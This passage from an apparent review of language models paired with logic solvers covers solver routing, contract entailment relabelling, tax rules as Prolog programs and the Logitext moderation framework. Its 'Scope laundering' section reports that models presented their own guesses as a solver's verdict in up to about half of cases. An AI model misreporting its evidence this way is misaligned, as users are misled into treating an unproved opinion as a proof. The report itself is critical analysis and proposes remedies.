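Other teams in the competition used a formal procedure every time and got better results. Kartáč and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a very small model, translate each sentence into LaTeX, a common notation for mathematics. A program then converted the LaTeX into input for the theorem prover Prover9, which decided every case. This method scored 95.8 percent on 500 of the same training syllogisms. The model scored 84.2 percent when it judged the arguments directly, and 79.2 percent when it judged its own formulas without the prover.

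Kartáč and colleagues attribute ten of the 21 remaining errors to wrong labels in the data and only two to clear mistranslations. The wrong labels will have affected FregeLogic's scores too.

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, checked arguments without a solver. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A", and a program looked that form up in a list of valid ones. This scored 100 percent on the 191 English test items, and at least nine teams did equally well. Gemini alone scored 98.4 percent, so the lookup corrected about three answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on arguments with placeholders instead of real things, and it scored 96.3 percent without a symbolic step.

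These test scores are not directly comparable with FregeLogic's cross-validation scores, but they suggest that its selective use of Z3 compensates for poor extraction. Calling Z3 selectively saves little computation, because Z3 takes about 7 milliseconds per case and the extraction adds one model call to the five that the classifiers already need.

### Matching the problem to a solver

Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, ask which solver suits a problem. A language model splits the input into separate problems, extracts the premises and the question, and assigns each problem one of four types. A router then picks the corresponding solver:

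| Type | Typical problem | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic programming | Applying simple rules to known facts, one after another | Pyke |
| First-order logic | Statements with "for all" or "there is" and several related things | Prover9 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Finding an order, schedule or allocation | MiniZinc |
| SMT | Checking whether a patient meets a clinical trial's conditions | Z3 |

The language model translates the problem into the solver's language and later matches the solver's output to an answer option.

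Xu and colleagues mixed 2,304 problems from five benchmarks. GPT-4o chose the expected solver for 98.0 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 99.3 percent. This test may be easier than it sounds, because all problems from a given benchmark have the same correct type and much the same layout, so a router could do well by recognising the benchmark. There were more routing mistakes on ordering puzzles with three objects than on longer ones, perhaps because short puzzles contain fewer clues to their type.

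The next table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent. In the middle column, the model answers directly but receives the router's output as a hint.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Direct answer with hint | Selected solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 82.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| ProofWriter | 45.5 | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| FOLIO | 63.7 | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| LogicalDeduction, seven objects | 67.3 | 74.4 | 95.6 |
| Clinical trials | 71.3 | 78.0 | 82.3 |
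| All problems | 65.1 | 75.1 | 92.1 |

The hint alone adds 10 points, and the solvers add another 17. FOLIO is again the exception, since GPT-4o with the hint does better there without a solver.

The abstract reports a gain of 27 percentage points for GPT-4o, measured against its score without the hint, and 6 points for DeepSeek, measured against its best score with the hint. Without the hint, DeepSeek's best score was 56.5 percent, and the solvers raised it by 17 points to 73.4 percent. Some of DeepSeek's other scores can't reflect its reasoning. With direct answers, it scored 7.8 percent on PrOntoQA, where guessing would score 50 percent, probably because of the answer format.

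We don't yet know how much choosing a solver for each problem improves on always using the same one. Xu and colleagues compared their router with random assignment, which scored 29.0 percent with GPT-4o. Random assignment picks the expected solver only a quarter of the time, so it was bound to score much lower. A single fixed solver would be a much stronger baseline. SatLM used Z3 for every task in 2023. In tests by Lam and colleagues, GPT-4o did better on ProofWriter with Prover9 than with Pyke, the solver that Xu and colleagues assign to that benchmark.

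The system was also less accurate when one prompt contained three problems. It got all three right 54.4 percent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o with chain of thought (27.3 percent). But if it had kept its 92.1 percent accuracy on single problems, it would have got all three right about 78 percent of the time.

Choosing a solver was much easier for small models than translating problems into the solver's input language. The table gives percentages on the mixed problems. The fine-tuned versions were trained on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations.

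| Model | Expected solver chosen | Best accuracy without solver | With selected solver | With solver, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7 | 60.8 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9 | 56.0 | 26.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 48.7 | 8.0 | 41.0 |

Before fine-tuning, 60 to 80 percent of the errors came from formulas that the solver could not run. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but even then only the model specialised in code scored higher with a solver than its own best score without one.

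Later systems identify a problem's type in different ways. *SymbolLKG* (2026) first turns the text into a graph, then picks Z3 if the graph contains many constraints, Prover9 if it consists mostly of rules, and Pyke for direct questions about relationships. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) sends algebra to a symbolic program and word problems to a small language model.

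### Which errors each signal lets through

| Signal | What the solver checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim (VERGE) | Claims that the model considers precise | False claims that the model wrongly sends to the judges, if the judges accept them |
| Disagreement (FregeLogic) | Cases with a 3–2 vote | Mistakes that at least four of five classifiers share |
| Type of problem (Xu and colleagues) | Every problem | Translations that run but misstate the problem |

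All three systems are vulnerable to mistranslation, but to different degrees. VERGE compares three translations of each claim, and FregeLogic limits the damage by not relying on Z3 in 92 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues' system, like Logic-LM, has no second answer to compare with the solver's. For GPT-4o, most of the remaining errors came from formulas that ran but were wrong, or from the model's matching of the solver's output to an answer option.

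Selecting by problem type also assumes that the whole text suits a solver. The published prompt requires one of the four types for every problem, even if the answer depends on how a word like "reasonable" is interpreted. VERGE can send such a claim to its judges. Its router sorted 94 percent of a small test set correctly, but that figure is not comparable to the 98 percent for GPT-4o, because separating precise claims from vague ones is harder than telling an ordering puzzle from a clinical trial.

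Running the solver on every case and flagging any answer it contradicts could catch shared mistakes, but FregeLogic's translations are too inaccurate for this to be much use. Z3 alone was wrong on about 240 of the 960 syllogisms, so it would raise around 200 false alarms on the undisputed cases and find at most 36 errors. With a translator as accurate as the one Kartáč and colleagues used, there would be few enough false alarms to review by hand.

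## Legal text under strict logic: contracts and tax rules

Contracts omit much of the background in law and business practice that their readers share but a solver lacks. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by giving contract clauses to five language models, with and without Z3. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared solvers with chain of thought.) With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the translator, Z3 made far fewer unsupported inferences than the model did alone. Adding Z3 lowered accuracy for the other four models. Logic has worked better on tax rules, where experts had already written the law as a program.

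### Why AR-LSAT is not a test of law

AR-LSAT comes from a law school admission test, but its questions are puzzles. Zhong and colleagues count about 43 percent that involve putting things in order, 39 percent that involve dividing people into groups, and a remainder that involve assigning things such as working days. In one, seven directors serve on two committees, and if A serves on committee X, then B serves on Y. *From LSAT* (2021) describes most of the questions as constraint satisfaction problems. All the rules are on the page and none of them is vague, whereas real legal text is rarely complete or free of vague terms.

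LSAC, which runs the exam, replaced these puzzles in August 2024 with more questions about short arguments. Two blind test takers had objected that they could not draw the diagrams people use to solve the puzzles. According to LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*, leaving out the puzzles changed the mean score of 218,243 test takers by a hundredth of a point. The new format also predicts first-year law grades almost exactly as well as the old one.

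Without a solver, GPT-OSS-120B, the open OpenAI model used in the VERGE ablations, answered 87.8 percent of AR-LSAT questions correctly. It scored only 66.0 percent on contract clauses, even though that task has three possible answers instead of five and always choosing the most common one would score 48 percent.

### Relabelling ContractNLI

Wang and colleagues relabelled part of ContractNLI, which compares non-disclosure agreements with fixed statements. They defined the labels by the solver's two queries, so Entailment, Contradiction and Neutral now mean entailed, contradicted and possible. A Neutral passage may therefore be unrelated to the statement, or it may be relevant but not settle the statement without an extra assumption. The table shows how many labels changed.

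| Original label | Now Neutral | Now Entailment | Now Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 71 | – | 1 |
| Contradiction | 18 | 1 | – |
| Neutral | – | 14 | 4 |

Of the 109 changed labels, 89 became Neutral. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing bridging assumptions, which are premises that the conclusion needs but the text does not state.

In one example, the recipient must use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to check is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The two sound alike, but they can be written as different formulas about a purpose p:

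- Passage: ∀p (MayUse(p) → DisclosedFor(p))
- Statement: ∀p (MayUse(p) → Stated(p))

To test for entailment, the solver looks for a case in which the passage holds and the statement fails. Suppose a company gives a bank its accounts so that the bank can value the business, but the agreement never mentions a valuation. The bank may still use the accounts for the valuation, since the company disclosed them for that purpose, so the passage does not entail the statement. It doesn't contradict the statement either, because another agreement with the same clause might state the purpose. The passage entails the statement only if the solver is also given the missing assumption that the agreement states every purpose of disclosure, written ∀p (DisclosedFor(p) → Stated(p)).

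The missing assumption may be written elsewhere in the same contract. Koreeda and Manning had annotators judge whole agreements, and the evidence for a label was spread over separate passages in 28 percent of the cases they analysed. The published examples in *Know Your Limits* use one short passage each, and Wang and colleagues leave reasoning over whole documents to future work. Some of the 89 labels may therefore have changed because the new premise was shorter rather than because the contract relied on an unwritten norm.

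A stricter definition also can't explain all the changes. It can turn Entailment or Contradiction into Neutral, but 18 labels changed from Neutral to one of the other two, and two switched between Entailment and Contradiction. These 20 changes must have other causes, such as mistakes, borderline judgements or a different amount of context. The same causes probably account for some of the 89 changes to Neutral.

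Two annotators agreed on 81.0 percent of the labels. Their kappa was 0.627, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether an item was Entailment or Neutral, and a logician settled them. Even people trained in formal reasoning were often unsure whether a passage needed an extra assumption, so a difference of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

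The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but its label totals add up to 500 (153 Entailment, 52 Contradiction and 295 Neutral). The final dataset has 610 examples because the researchers added slightly altered statements that the passages prove or disprove. The 48 percent baseline matches 295 Neutral examples out of 610, so the dataset probably grew from 500 to 610 with no new Neutral examples. Relabelling would then have changed 22 percent of the labels, or 27 percent if the correct number of relabelled examples is 400.

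### Four ways of answering

Wang and colleagues compared four methods. With the simple prompt, the model reads the annotation guidelines and answers directly. With the structured prompt, it gets the instructions for formalization but still answers directly. In the third, the model translates the passage and the statement into formulas and gives the verdict itself. In the fourth, Z3 gives the verdict on the formulas. The table shows accuracy in percent.

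| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

The paper's conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy holds for all five models only if the baseline is the structured prompt, which did worse than the simple prompt every time. Compared with the simple prompt, judging formulas helped only three models. Claude gained 19.9 points, Qwen 4.0 and Llama 2.7, while GPT-OSS lost 0.7 and DeepSeek lost 4.2. The average gain across the four models other than Claude is less than half a point.

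Z3 improved on the simple prompt only for Claude. DeepSeek and Llama did worse with Z3 than a system that always answers Neutral, and Qwen did about equally well. Invalid code explains part of this. The models had three rounds to repair their Z3 programs, and the following shares were still invalid afterwards:

| Model | Invalid after three repairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.1% |
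| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% |

These figures include programs whose premises contradicted each other. The scores seem to count invalid programs as wrong answers. Without the invalid programs, DeepSeek's accuracy would be about 59 percent and Qwen's about 57 percent, still well below their results with the simple prompt.

Claude's reported accuracy with Z3 also doesn't match its error rates. The paper lists how often each method confused one label with another, and Claude's six error rates with Z3 add up to 12.0 percent. Its accuracy would then be 88 percent, above the 83.0 percent it reached by judging the formulas itself. But the paper reports 74.5 percent, which implies an error rate of 25.5 percent. Invalid code can't explain the difference because Claude produced none. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same 25.5 percent as the share of cases in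 which Claude's code had errors. If that figure was used here by mistake, Z3 was the most accurate method for the best translator.

### Fewer unsupported entailments

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but in a contract review it may be worse to report a guarantee that the text does not give than to overlook one that it does. The next table separates these two errors. An unsupported entailment is a Neutral item that the method calls entailed, and a missed entailment is an entailed item that it calls Neutral. Both are percentages of all samples.

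| Model | Unsupported: simple prompt | Unsupported: model judges formulas | Unsupported: Z3 | Missed: simple prompt | Missed: Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

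Claude's unsupported entailments fell from 20.3 percent of samples with the simple prompt to 3.9 percent with Z3. About 48 percent of the samples are Neutral, so these errors affected roughly 42 percent of Neutral samples with the simple prompt and 8 percent with Z3. Missed entailments rose by about three points, which many users would accept for the drop in unsupported ones.

More than two thirds of this reduction came from writing the formulas. Claude's rate had already fallen to 8.9 percent when it judged the formulas itself, and using Z3 lowered it by another five points. For GPT-OSS, Z3 produced slightly more unsupported entailments than the model did when it judged the formulas itself.

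The other models' miss rates for real entailments rose much more with Z3. Llama's rose from 4.2 to 27.3 percent. A low rate of unsupported entailments is valuable only if the system still finds most of the real ones, since a system that always answered Neutral would never produce an unsupported entailment.

Some of the remaining errors probably come from the translation prompt, which tells the model to write assumptions from the legal context as formulas, even though the labels count such assumptions as unsupported. In one example, the passage requires each party to return all materials on request. The model added formulas about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement, neither of which the passage mentions. Z3 can't distinguish these added formulas from premises in the contract.

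### Scope laundering

A model that judges formulas itself may present its answer as a solver's output. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when the model reports Entailment or Contradiction but Z3 returns Neutral on the same formulas. Rates ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Excluding cases with invalid input lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent, so much of the higher figure comes from claims for which Z3 gave no usable verdict.

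When a model presents its own guess as the solver's verdict, the answer can still be correct. If the translation leaves out a premise, Z3 returns Neutral, but the model may guess the right answer from the names in the formulas. This misleads the user about the evidence, because the answer looks proved when it is only the model's opinion.

The prompt asked the models to classify each item by running the solver, but the paper doesn't describe any tool for running it, so the models may have had no way to follow the instruction. One remedy is to take the verdict directly from the solver, as VERGE does, and never from a model's report of it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies this separation to legal reasoning, using a small checking program that works only on the formal version of the law and that the language model can't influence.

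The opposite mistake, in which the model misses an Entailment or Contradiction that Z3 correctly returns, is much rarer. It occurred in 0.7 percent of cases for GPT-OSS and up to 4.4 percent for Claude. The paper calls this "implicit constraint blindness". One cause was that the models tended to overlook a "for all" condition inside a "there is" formula.

### Is strict entailment the right standard?

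A lawyer could reasonably object to many of the new labels. For example, people normally understand a contractual duty to exclude illegal acts, even if the contract doesn't mention them. A strict checker would mark a legally sound conclusion as unproved if it depended on this norm. Wang and Gilpin (2026) accept this point in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*. They treat legal interpretation and formal logic as different kinds of reasoning and do not regard the original labels as errors.

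The argument for strict entailment is that readers need to know what a source supports by itself. A legal assistant may cite a real clause that supports less than the assistant claims, which is harder to notice than an invented citation. A model that reads like a lawyer will often go beyond the source, because interpretation involves filling gaps. A strict check reveals the gap, and a lawyer can then decide whether the assumption that fills it is justified.

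But the strict standard also relies on background knowledge. Under the annotation guidelines, "must disclose" entails "may disclose". This requires the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which ordinary first-order logic does not contain. In another example, the passage applies the parties' undertakings to all information disclosed, however it is disclosed or recorded. The new label for "Confidential Information may include verbally conveyed information" is Neutral, because the inference requires the assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing. "Confidential Information may include recorded information" counts as entailed, although it also requires an assumption, that the information covered by the undertakings is Confidential Information. The annotators had to use their judgment to decide which assumptions were too obvious to count.

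The original labels are also a poor record of how lawyers read contracts. Wang and Gilpin attribute them to legally trained annotators, but Koreeda and Manning, who made the dataset, describe a computational linguist working with crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Paralegals reviewed only the 17 statements. The relabelling therefore compares strict entailment with an informed lay reading, and the gap between logic and a practising lawyer's judgement could be larger or smaller.

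Strict entailment is the more useful test for checking a citation, but someone deciding whether to sign a contract also needs to know how a court would probably read it.

### Asking a lawyer about the missing assumption

Wang and colleagues propose a way to use both standards. When the solver returns Neutral, the system would search for the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict to Entailment or Contradiction. It would then ask a lawyer whether contract law or the context establishes them. For the clause about the purpose of disclosure, it would ask whether the agreement states every such purpose. If the lawyer says yes, the statement follows; otherwise, the contract leaves the matter open. Wang and Gilpin add that a large or complicated set of assumptions would be a sign that the case is hard to interpret.

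Neither paper tests the proposal with lawyers. To be useful, the search would have to choose from a limited list of possible assumptions, written by a person or a language model. Otherwise, the smallest set that makes a statement follow can always be the statement itself, the same loophole that affects VeriCoT. The system should also look for assumptions that lead to the opposite verdict, or its question could steer the lawyer towards one answer. Wang and colleagues want to use the correction subsets of Singh and colleagues, but these identify claims to remove from an inconsistent set, whereas resolving a Neutral verdict means adding an assumption to a consistent one.

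*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a related search that avoids the loophole. It encodes financial regulations as fixed formulas and the facts of a case as formulas that Z3 may relax, then adds the condition that no penalty applies. If these formulas can't all be true together, the company has broken a rule, and Z3 searches for the smallest change to the facts that would bring the company into compliance. The search can't assume the conclusion because it can only change those facts.

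Statutes can make such lists easier to write, since they often state the conditions for each rule. LexGuard, the system in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), uses Z3 to check separately whether the facts meet the conditions of an article, a clause and an exception. If model agents acting as prosecutor and defence supply conflicting facts, the unsat core shows where they conflict.

### Tax rules as logic programs

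Experts who translate a statute by hand can settle its unstated assumptions once, rather than separately for each later case. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme measured how much this helps on the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax somebody owes. They used Prolog instead of an SMT solver and counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar.

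The model either calculated the tax directly, wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, or translated only the facts. When translating only the facts, it used the expert translation of the statutes and received five similar cases with their translations. If a program failed or ran for more than ten seconds, the system abstained. In some tests, it also abstained unless two attempts gave the same answer.

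The researchers assigned a cost to each outcome:

- An overpayment costs the amount overpaid.
- An underpayment of more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the tax owed, whichever is larger, costs 20 percent of the shortfall, as under US penalty rules.
- An abstention costs $270, the average amount that an American spends on filing taxes.
- Correct answers and smaller underpayments cost nothing.

A tax service that paid for its own mistakes would have to charge this average to break even, not counting the cost of running the model.

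| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-4.1, expert rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, expert rules, two runs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
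| GPT-5, expert rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, expert rules, two runs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

A system that always abstained would cost $270 per case. GPT-5's direct answers cost slightly more than that, although 76 percent were correct. When GPT-5 wrote the whole program, it got fewer cases right, but the cost fell by more than half because it also gave fewer wrong answers.

A few large errors can dominate the cost. With expert rules, GPT-5's nine wrong answers cost about $228 in total, while GPT-4.1's eight cost about $23,400. Requiring two runs to agree therefore helped GPT-4.1 a great deal. For GPT-5 it nearly doubled the cost, because it added five abstentions at $270 each and did not reduce the cost of the errors. (The paper's text credits the $15.78 to two agreeing runs, but its results list it for a single run.)

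When GPT-4.1 answered only if its direct calculation matched its Prolog result, it made no mistakes in 47 answers. But it abstained on the other 53 cases, which brought the cost to $143.10, more than the cheapest policy cost.

With the expert rules, chat models did better than reasoning models from the same family in three of four pairs. DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while DeepSeek-R1 got 40. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to work out the deduction themselves when they only need to copy the format of the examples. The low cost figures don't include the expert's work on the statutes and example cases. Translation is much harder to rely on without a hand-written version of the law, and VeriCoT verified only about 15 percent of its SARA answers.

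*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with Prolog for 12 models, again using the expert rules. On tax amounts, Prolog improved every model's accuracy, by 72 points for GPT-4o but only one point for GPT-5.1. On questions about whether a statement follows, Prolog lowered every model's accuracy. The loss came from questions without calculations, such as whether somebody is a dependent, where the models averaged 89 percent with direct answers and 79 percent with Prolog.

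Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised SARA by asking them to pick out its original wording from paraphrases. After correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90 percent and GPT-4o less than 30 percent. They then changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases. On entailment questions that need calculation, average accuracy fell from 93 to 78 percent for direct answers, but only from 94 to 92 percent with Prolog. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference, because the tax amounts in the new false statements are only 1 to 5 percent off. A model without a calculator would have difficulty rejecting them even if it had never seen the dataset.

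## Vague conditions inside a formula: Logitext

A lawyer can often supply an assumption missing from a contract clause, but adding assumptions doesn't settle what a vague word means. Suppose a forum's only rule for removing posts is "Remove a post if it is threatening and names a private person". If t stands for "the post is threatening" and p for "the post names a private person", moderators remove a post exactly when t ∧ p is true. The rule's logic is simple, but "threatening" is a vague predicate, a condition with no sharp boundary between true and false, and no formula defines it.

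Expressing "threatening" in logic requires inventing an axiom, such as "a post that contains a form of the word 'kill' is threatening". This axiom would flag "You killed it on stage last night" and miss "I know which school your children go to". The opposite approach is to give the whole rule to a language model. The model may judge the tone well, but it isn't guaranteed to apply the "and" correctly, and real policies can contain twenty conditions with exceptions. VERGE falls between these approaches. It sends vague claims to model judges and uses axioms to link them to the other formulas.

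In *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, Stern and colleagues (2026) propose a different approach, a system called Logitext. It keeps every condition in words and turns only the "and", "or" and "not" between conditions into logic.

### Marking up a policy

A Logitext document is an ordinary text with added markup. The markup gives each condition a name, such as C1, and states how the named conditions combine. Oh and colleagues call the marked conditions natural language text constraints. In their main example, a policy defines disruptive messages as follows:

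disruptive = C1 ∧ C2 ∧ (C3 ∨ C4 ∨ C5)

C1 means that the message addresses a group, and C2 means that ethnicity, gender or a similar trait defines the group. The other three stand for bias, violence and genocide.

A condition can also use a result from the logic. The same policy describes an immediate threat partly as a message that expresses "a violent or genocidal intention", and the markup sets this phrase equal to C4 ∨ C5. The solver's result becomes context for the model's next judgement. Logic-LM and similar systems can't do this, because the model's work on the problem ends before the solver starts.

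The markup is also a translation and can be wrong. For example, C4 is true of any message "related to murder", so a news report about a murder would count as expressing a violent intention.

### The loop between solver and model

In ordinary SMT, an arithmetic component checks the truth values that the solver proposes. Logitext uses a language model to do the same for conditions written in words, which is why Oh and colleagues describe the language model as a theory within SMT.

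If the post already exists, the solver has almost nothing to do. The model judges each condition, and the formula gives the result.

The solver is more useful when the text is unknown. Suppose the forum wants to test its moderators with posts that come close to breaking the rule but don't, so t ∧ p must be false. The loop could run like this:

1. Z3 proposes truth values that fit the rule, such as t false and p true.
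2. The model writes a post to match: "Jane Miller from number 12 had better move her car, or else."
3. The model tests each condition against the post. It finds p true, as required, but it also finds t true.
4. Logitext reports the failed condition to the model, which rewrites the post: "Jane Miller from number 12 has bought a new car." This version passes.
5. If no version passes within a fixed number of rounds, Logitext adds a constraint that forbids this combination of values. Z3 then proposes another, such as t true and p false.

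When a combination of values fails, Logitext rules out only that complete combination, whereas an ordinary SMT solver rules out every combination containing the values that conflict. In a policy with 20 conditions, any two of them are both true in 262,144 combinations. If no text can satisfy both, Logitext may have to reject many of these combinations one at a time.

An "unsatisfiable" result from Logitext may mean only that the language model failed to write a suitable text for any of the combinations, whereas the same result from Z3 alone is a proof that no solution exists.

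### Generating examples

Oh and colleagues built a benchmark from five content moderation policies on drugs, politics, religion, bullying and fraud. Each policy is two to five pages long and has 6 to 22 marked conditions. They added five tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and five from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of general language tasks with written instructions. For each task, they tested whether Logitext could write one text that meets given conditions, write many such texts, and classify existing texts.

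The second test measures coverage, which here means the number of valid examples, each for a different combination of truth values, that a system produces in 3,000 seconds. It does not mean the share of claims on which a formal check returns a verdict. Under the formula above, seven combinations make a message disruptive, because C1 and C2 must be true along with at least one of the other three conditions. Full coverage would mean one example for each of the seven.

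Logitext nearly always found a single text that met the conditions, even with the small model GPT-5-nano. GPT-5 did worse when given the whole task as a prompt, especially on the moderation policies. Logitext also produced more examples within the time limit, and its advantage was greatest with GPT-5-nano. Z3 finds new combinations almost instantly, so most of the time goes into writing and testing texts, which a small model does faster.

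In a separate test, the models had to list every combination of truth values that satisfies a policy. GPT-5 missed more than 99 percent of the combinations that Z3 can list. This was unavoidable for the longest policies, since 22 conditions have about 4.2 million combinations, too many for a model to write out. A model that can run code could list them with a short program. Z3's list may also include combinations that no message could fit, because Z3 treats each condition as a true-or-false variable and ignores its meaning. For example, a message that targets no group can't target an ethnic group, but Z3 allows C1 to be false and C2 to be true unless the markup forbids it.

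In the coverage test without stored results from earlier attempts, rewriting raised the success rate from 65 percent with one round to 93 percent with eight for GPT-5, and from 34 to 86 percent for GPT-5-nano. But success here means that the model's own test accepted the text, and more rounds give a bad text more chances to pass. If the test wrongly accepted 5 percent of bad texts, independently each time, there would be a 34 percent chance that at least one of eight bad attempts passed.

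The paper plots the number of model calls per example without stating figures, but its pseudocode allows a rough estimate. Each round takes one call to write the text and one to test each condition, so 22 conditions would require 23 calls per round, or 184 for eight rounds. The prompt printed in the paper tests all the conditions in a single call, which would reduce the total to 16.

### Accuracy on existing texts

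The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, at classifying existing texts. With few-shot prompting, the model sees solved examples and answers directly. In the second method, it writes Z3 code for the whole question. The first five tasks are from LegalBench, with 100 texts each, and the others are from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 50 each.

| Task | Few-shot | Z3 code | Logitext |
|---|---|---|---|
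| Warranty duration | 50 | 19 | 61 |
| Federal court jurisdiction | 76 | 35 | 83 |
| Housing law | 50 | 34 | 60 |
| Supply chains, best practice | 58 | 2 | 59 |
| Supply chains, certification | 72 | 57 | 33 |
| Faulty questions | 41 | 44 | 50 |
| Inappropriate passages | 78 | 69 | 80 |
| Abusive comments | 75 | 38 | 63 |
| Conditional events | 87 | 49 | 59 |
| Static events | 57 | 56 | 69 |
| Average | 64.4 | 40.3 | 61.7 |

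Logitext beat few-shot prompting on seven of the ten tasks, by 1 to 12 points. It scored 12, 28 and 39 points lower on the other three, so its average is lower overall and on each of the two collections. According to the abstract, Logitext improves accuracy on both collections, which is true of most tasks but not the averages. Beating the Z3 code is weak evidence for Logitext, because a score of 2 percent on yes-or-no questions is far below guessing and probably reflects programs that failed.

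Logitext had the highest accuracy of the three methods on the moderation policies, but the test used only 12 texts per policy, and Oh and colleagues had not yet repeated it on a larger sample.

The Logitext paper traces the losses to two causes. Sometimes the person who marked up the document treated a list of examples as a list of requirements. In other cases, the model misjudged a single condition but answered correctly when it considered the whole text.

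Errors on single conditions add up, much as translation errors do in a long proof. The fraud policy lists eleven kinds of offence and one exception for legitimate promotional codes. Logitext clears a harmless message with no such code only if the model finds that none of the eleven applies. If the model judged each offence correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, Logitext would clear only 80 percent of these messages.

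Oh and colleagues also compared each model's direct answers on the moderation policies with the result of applying the formula separately to the model's judgements of the individual conditions. Using the formula helped the smaller models much more than the stronger ones. The strongest model in that test was GPT-5, so the benefit is probably smaller still for the leading models of late 2026.

### Sound reasoning from unreliable answers

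Z3 guarantees that the result follows from the truth values it receives, but it can't check whether the model correctly labeled a post as threatening.

The model also isn't guaranteed to give the same answer twice. Oh and colleagues measured this by running messages through the full version of the disruptive behaviour policy 100 times each with GPT-4.1-nano. For most conditions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. Random variation was therefore a minor problem in this test, and voting across repeated answers would have helped little.

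The model misjudged at least one condition for most messages, and it was consistently wrong about whether a message targets a group defined by gender. This error often doesn't change the result, because gender is one of seven alternatives and only one has to apply. A false "yes" for gender makes no difference if the message targets a nationality, but it makes the whole condition true if the message targets football fans, who fit none of the seven.

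An example in the paper has a more basic fault. The model had to write a text with a political reference but no party, political activity, politician or royal family. It wrote about a video game with a Capitol-like dome on the skyline. The test marked all four unwanted conditions as true, but its reasons imply they were false. For political activity, the reason was "The text is about gaming, not politics." Logitext then prompted the model to correct all four. The testing prompt shows the required value next to each condition, so the model may have written "true" to mean "meets the requirement". Showing this value could also bias the test towards it.

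*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal guarantee for a similar arrangement, in which a model judges the basic statements and a logical reasoner draws conclusions from those judgments. The reasoner requires each statement to keep the same truth value throughout a proof, but repeated calls to a model may return different values. The system therefore stores each answer and reuses it. This makes the reasoning sound and complete relative to the model's answers, which can still be wrong.

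Their system also asks the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it, so the result can be true, false, both or neither. The model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the answer depends on who counts as the discoverer. The system uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't make every other claim follow. It could therefore keep reasoning about 940 statements on drug safety in which it found 92 contradictions, including one involving the inference that opioids are not addictive.

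Asking both ways raised the F1 score by about 6 points on questions derived from two factual benchmarks. But the system abstained on uncertain and inconsistent cases, so the improvement applies to fewer questions.

Logitext's test has to return true or false, even for a post that is only arguably threatening, where "neither" would be a sensible verdict. Adding that third verdict would still require the model to set a boundary between "neither" and "true".

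### Measuring uncertainty in the formalization

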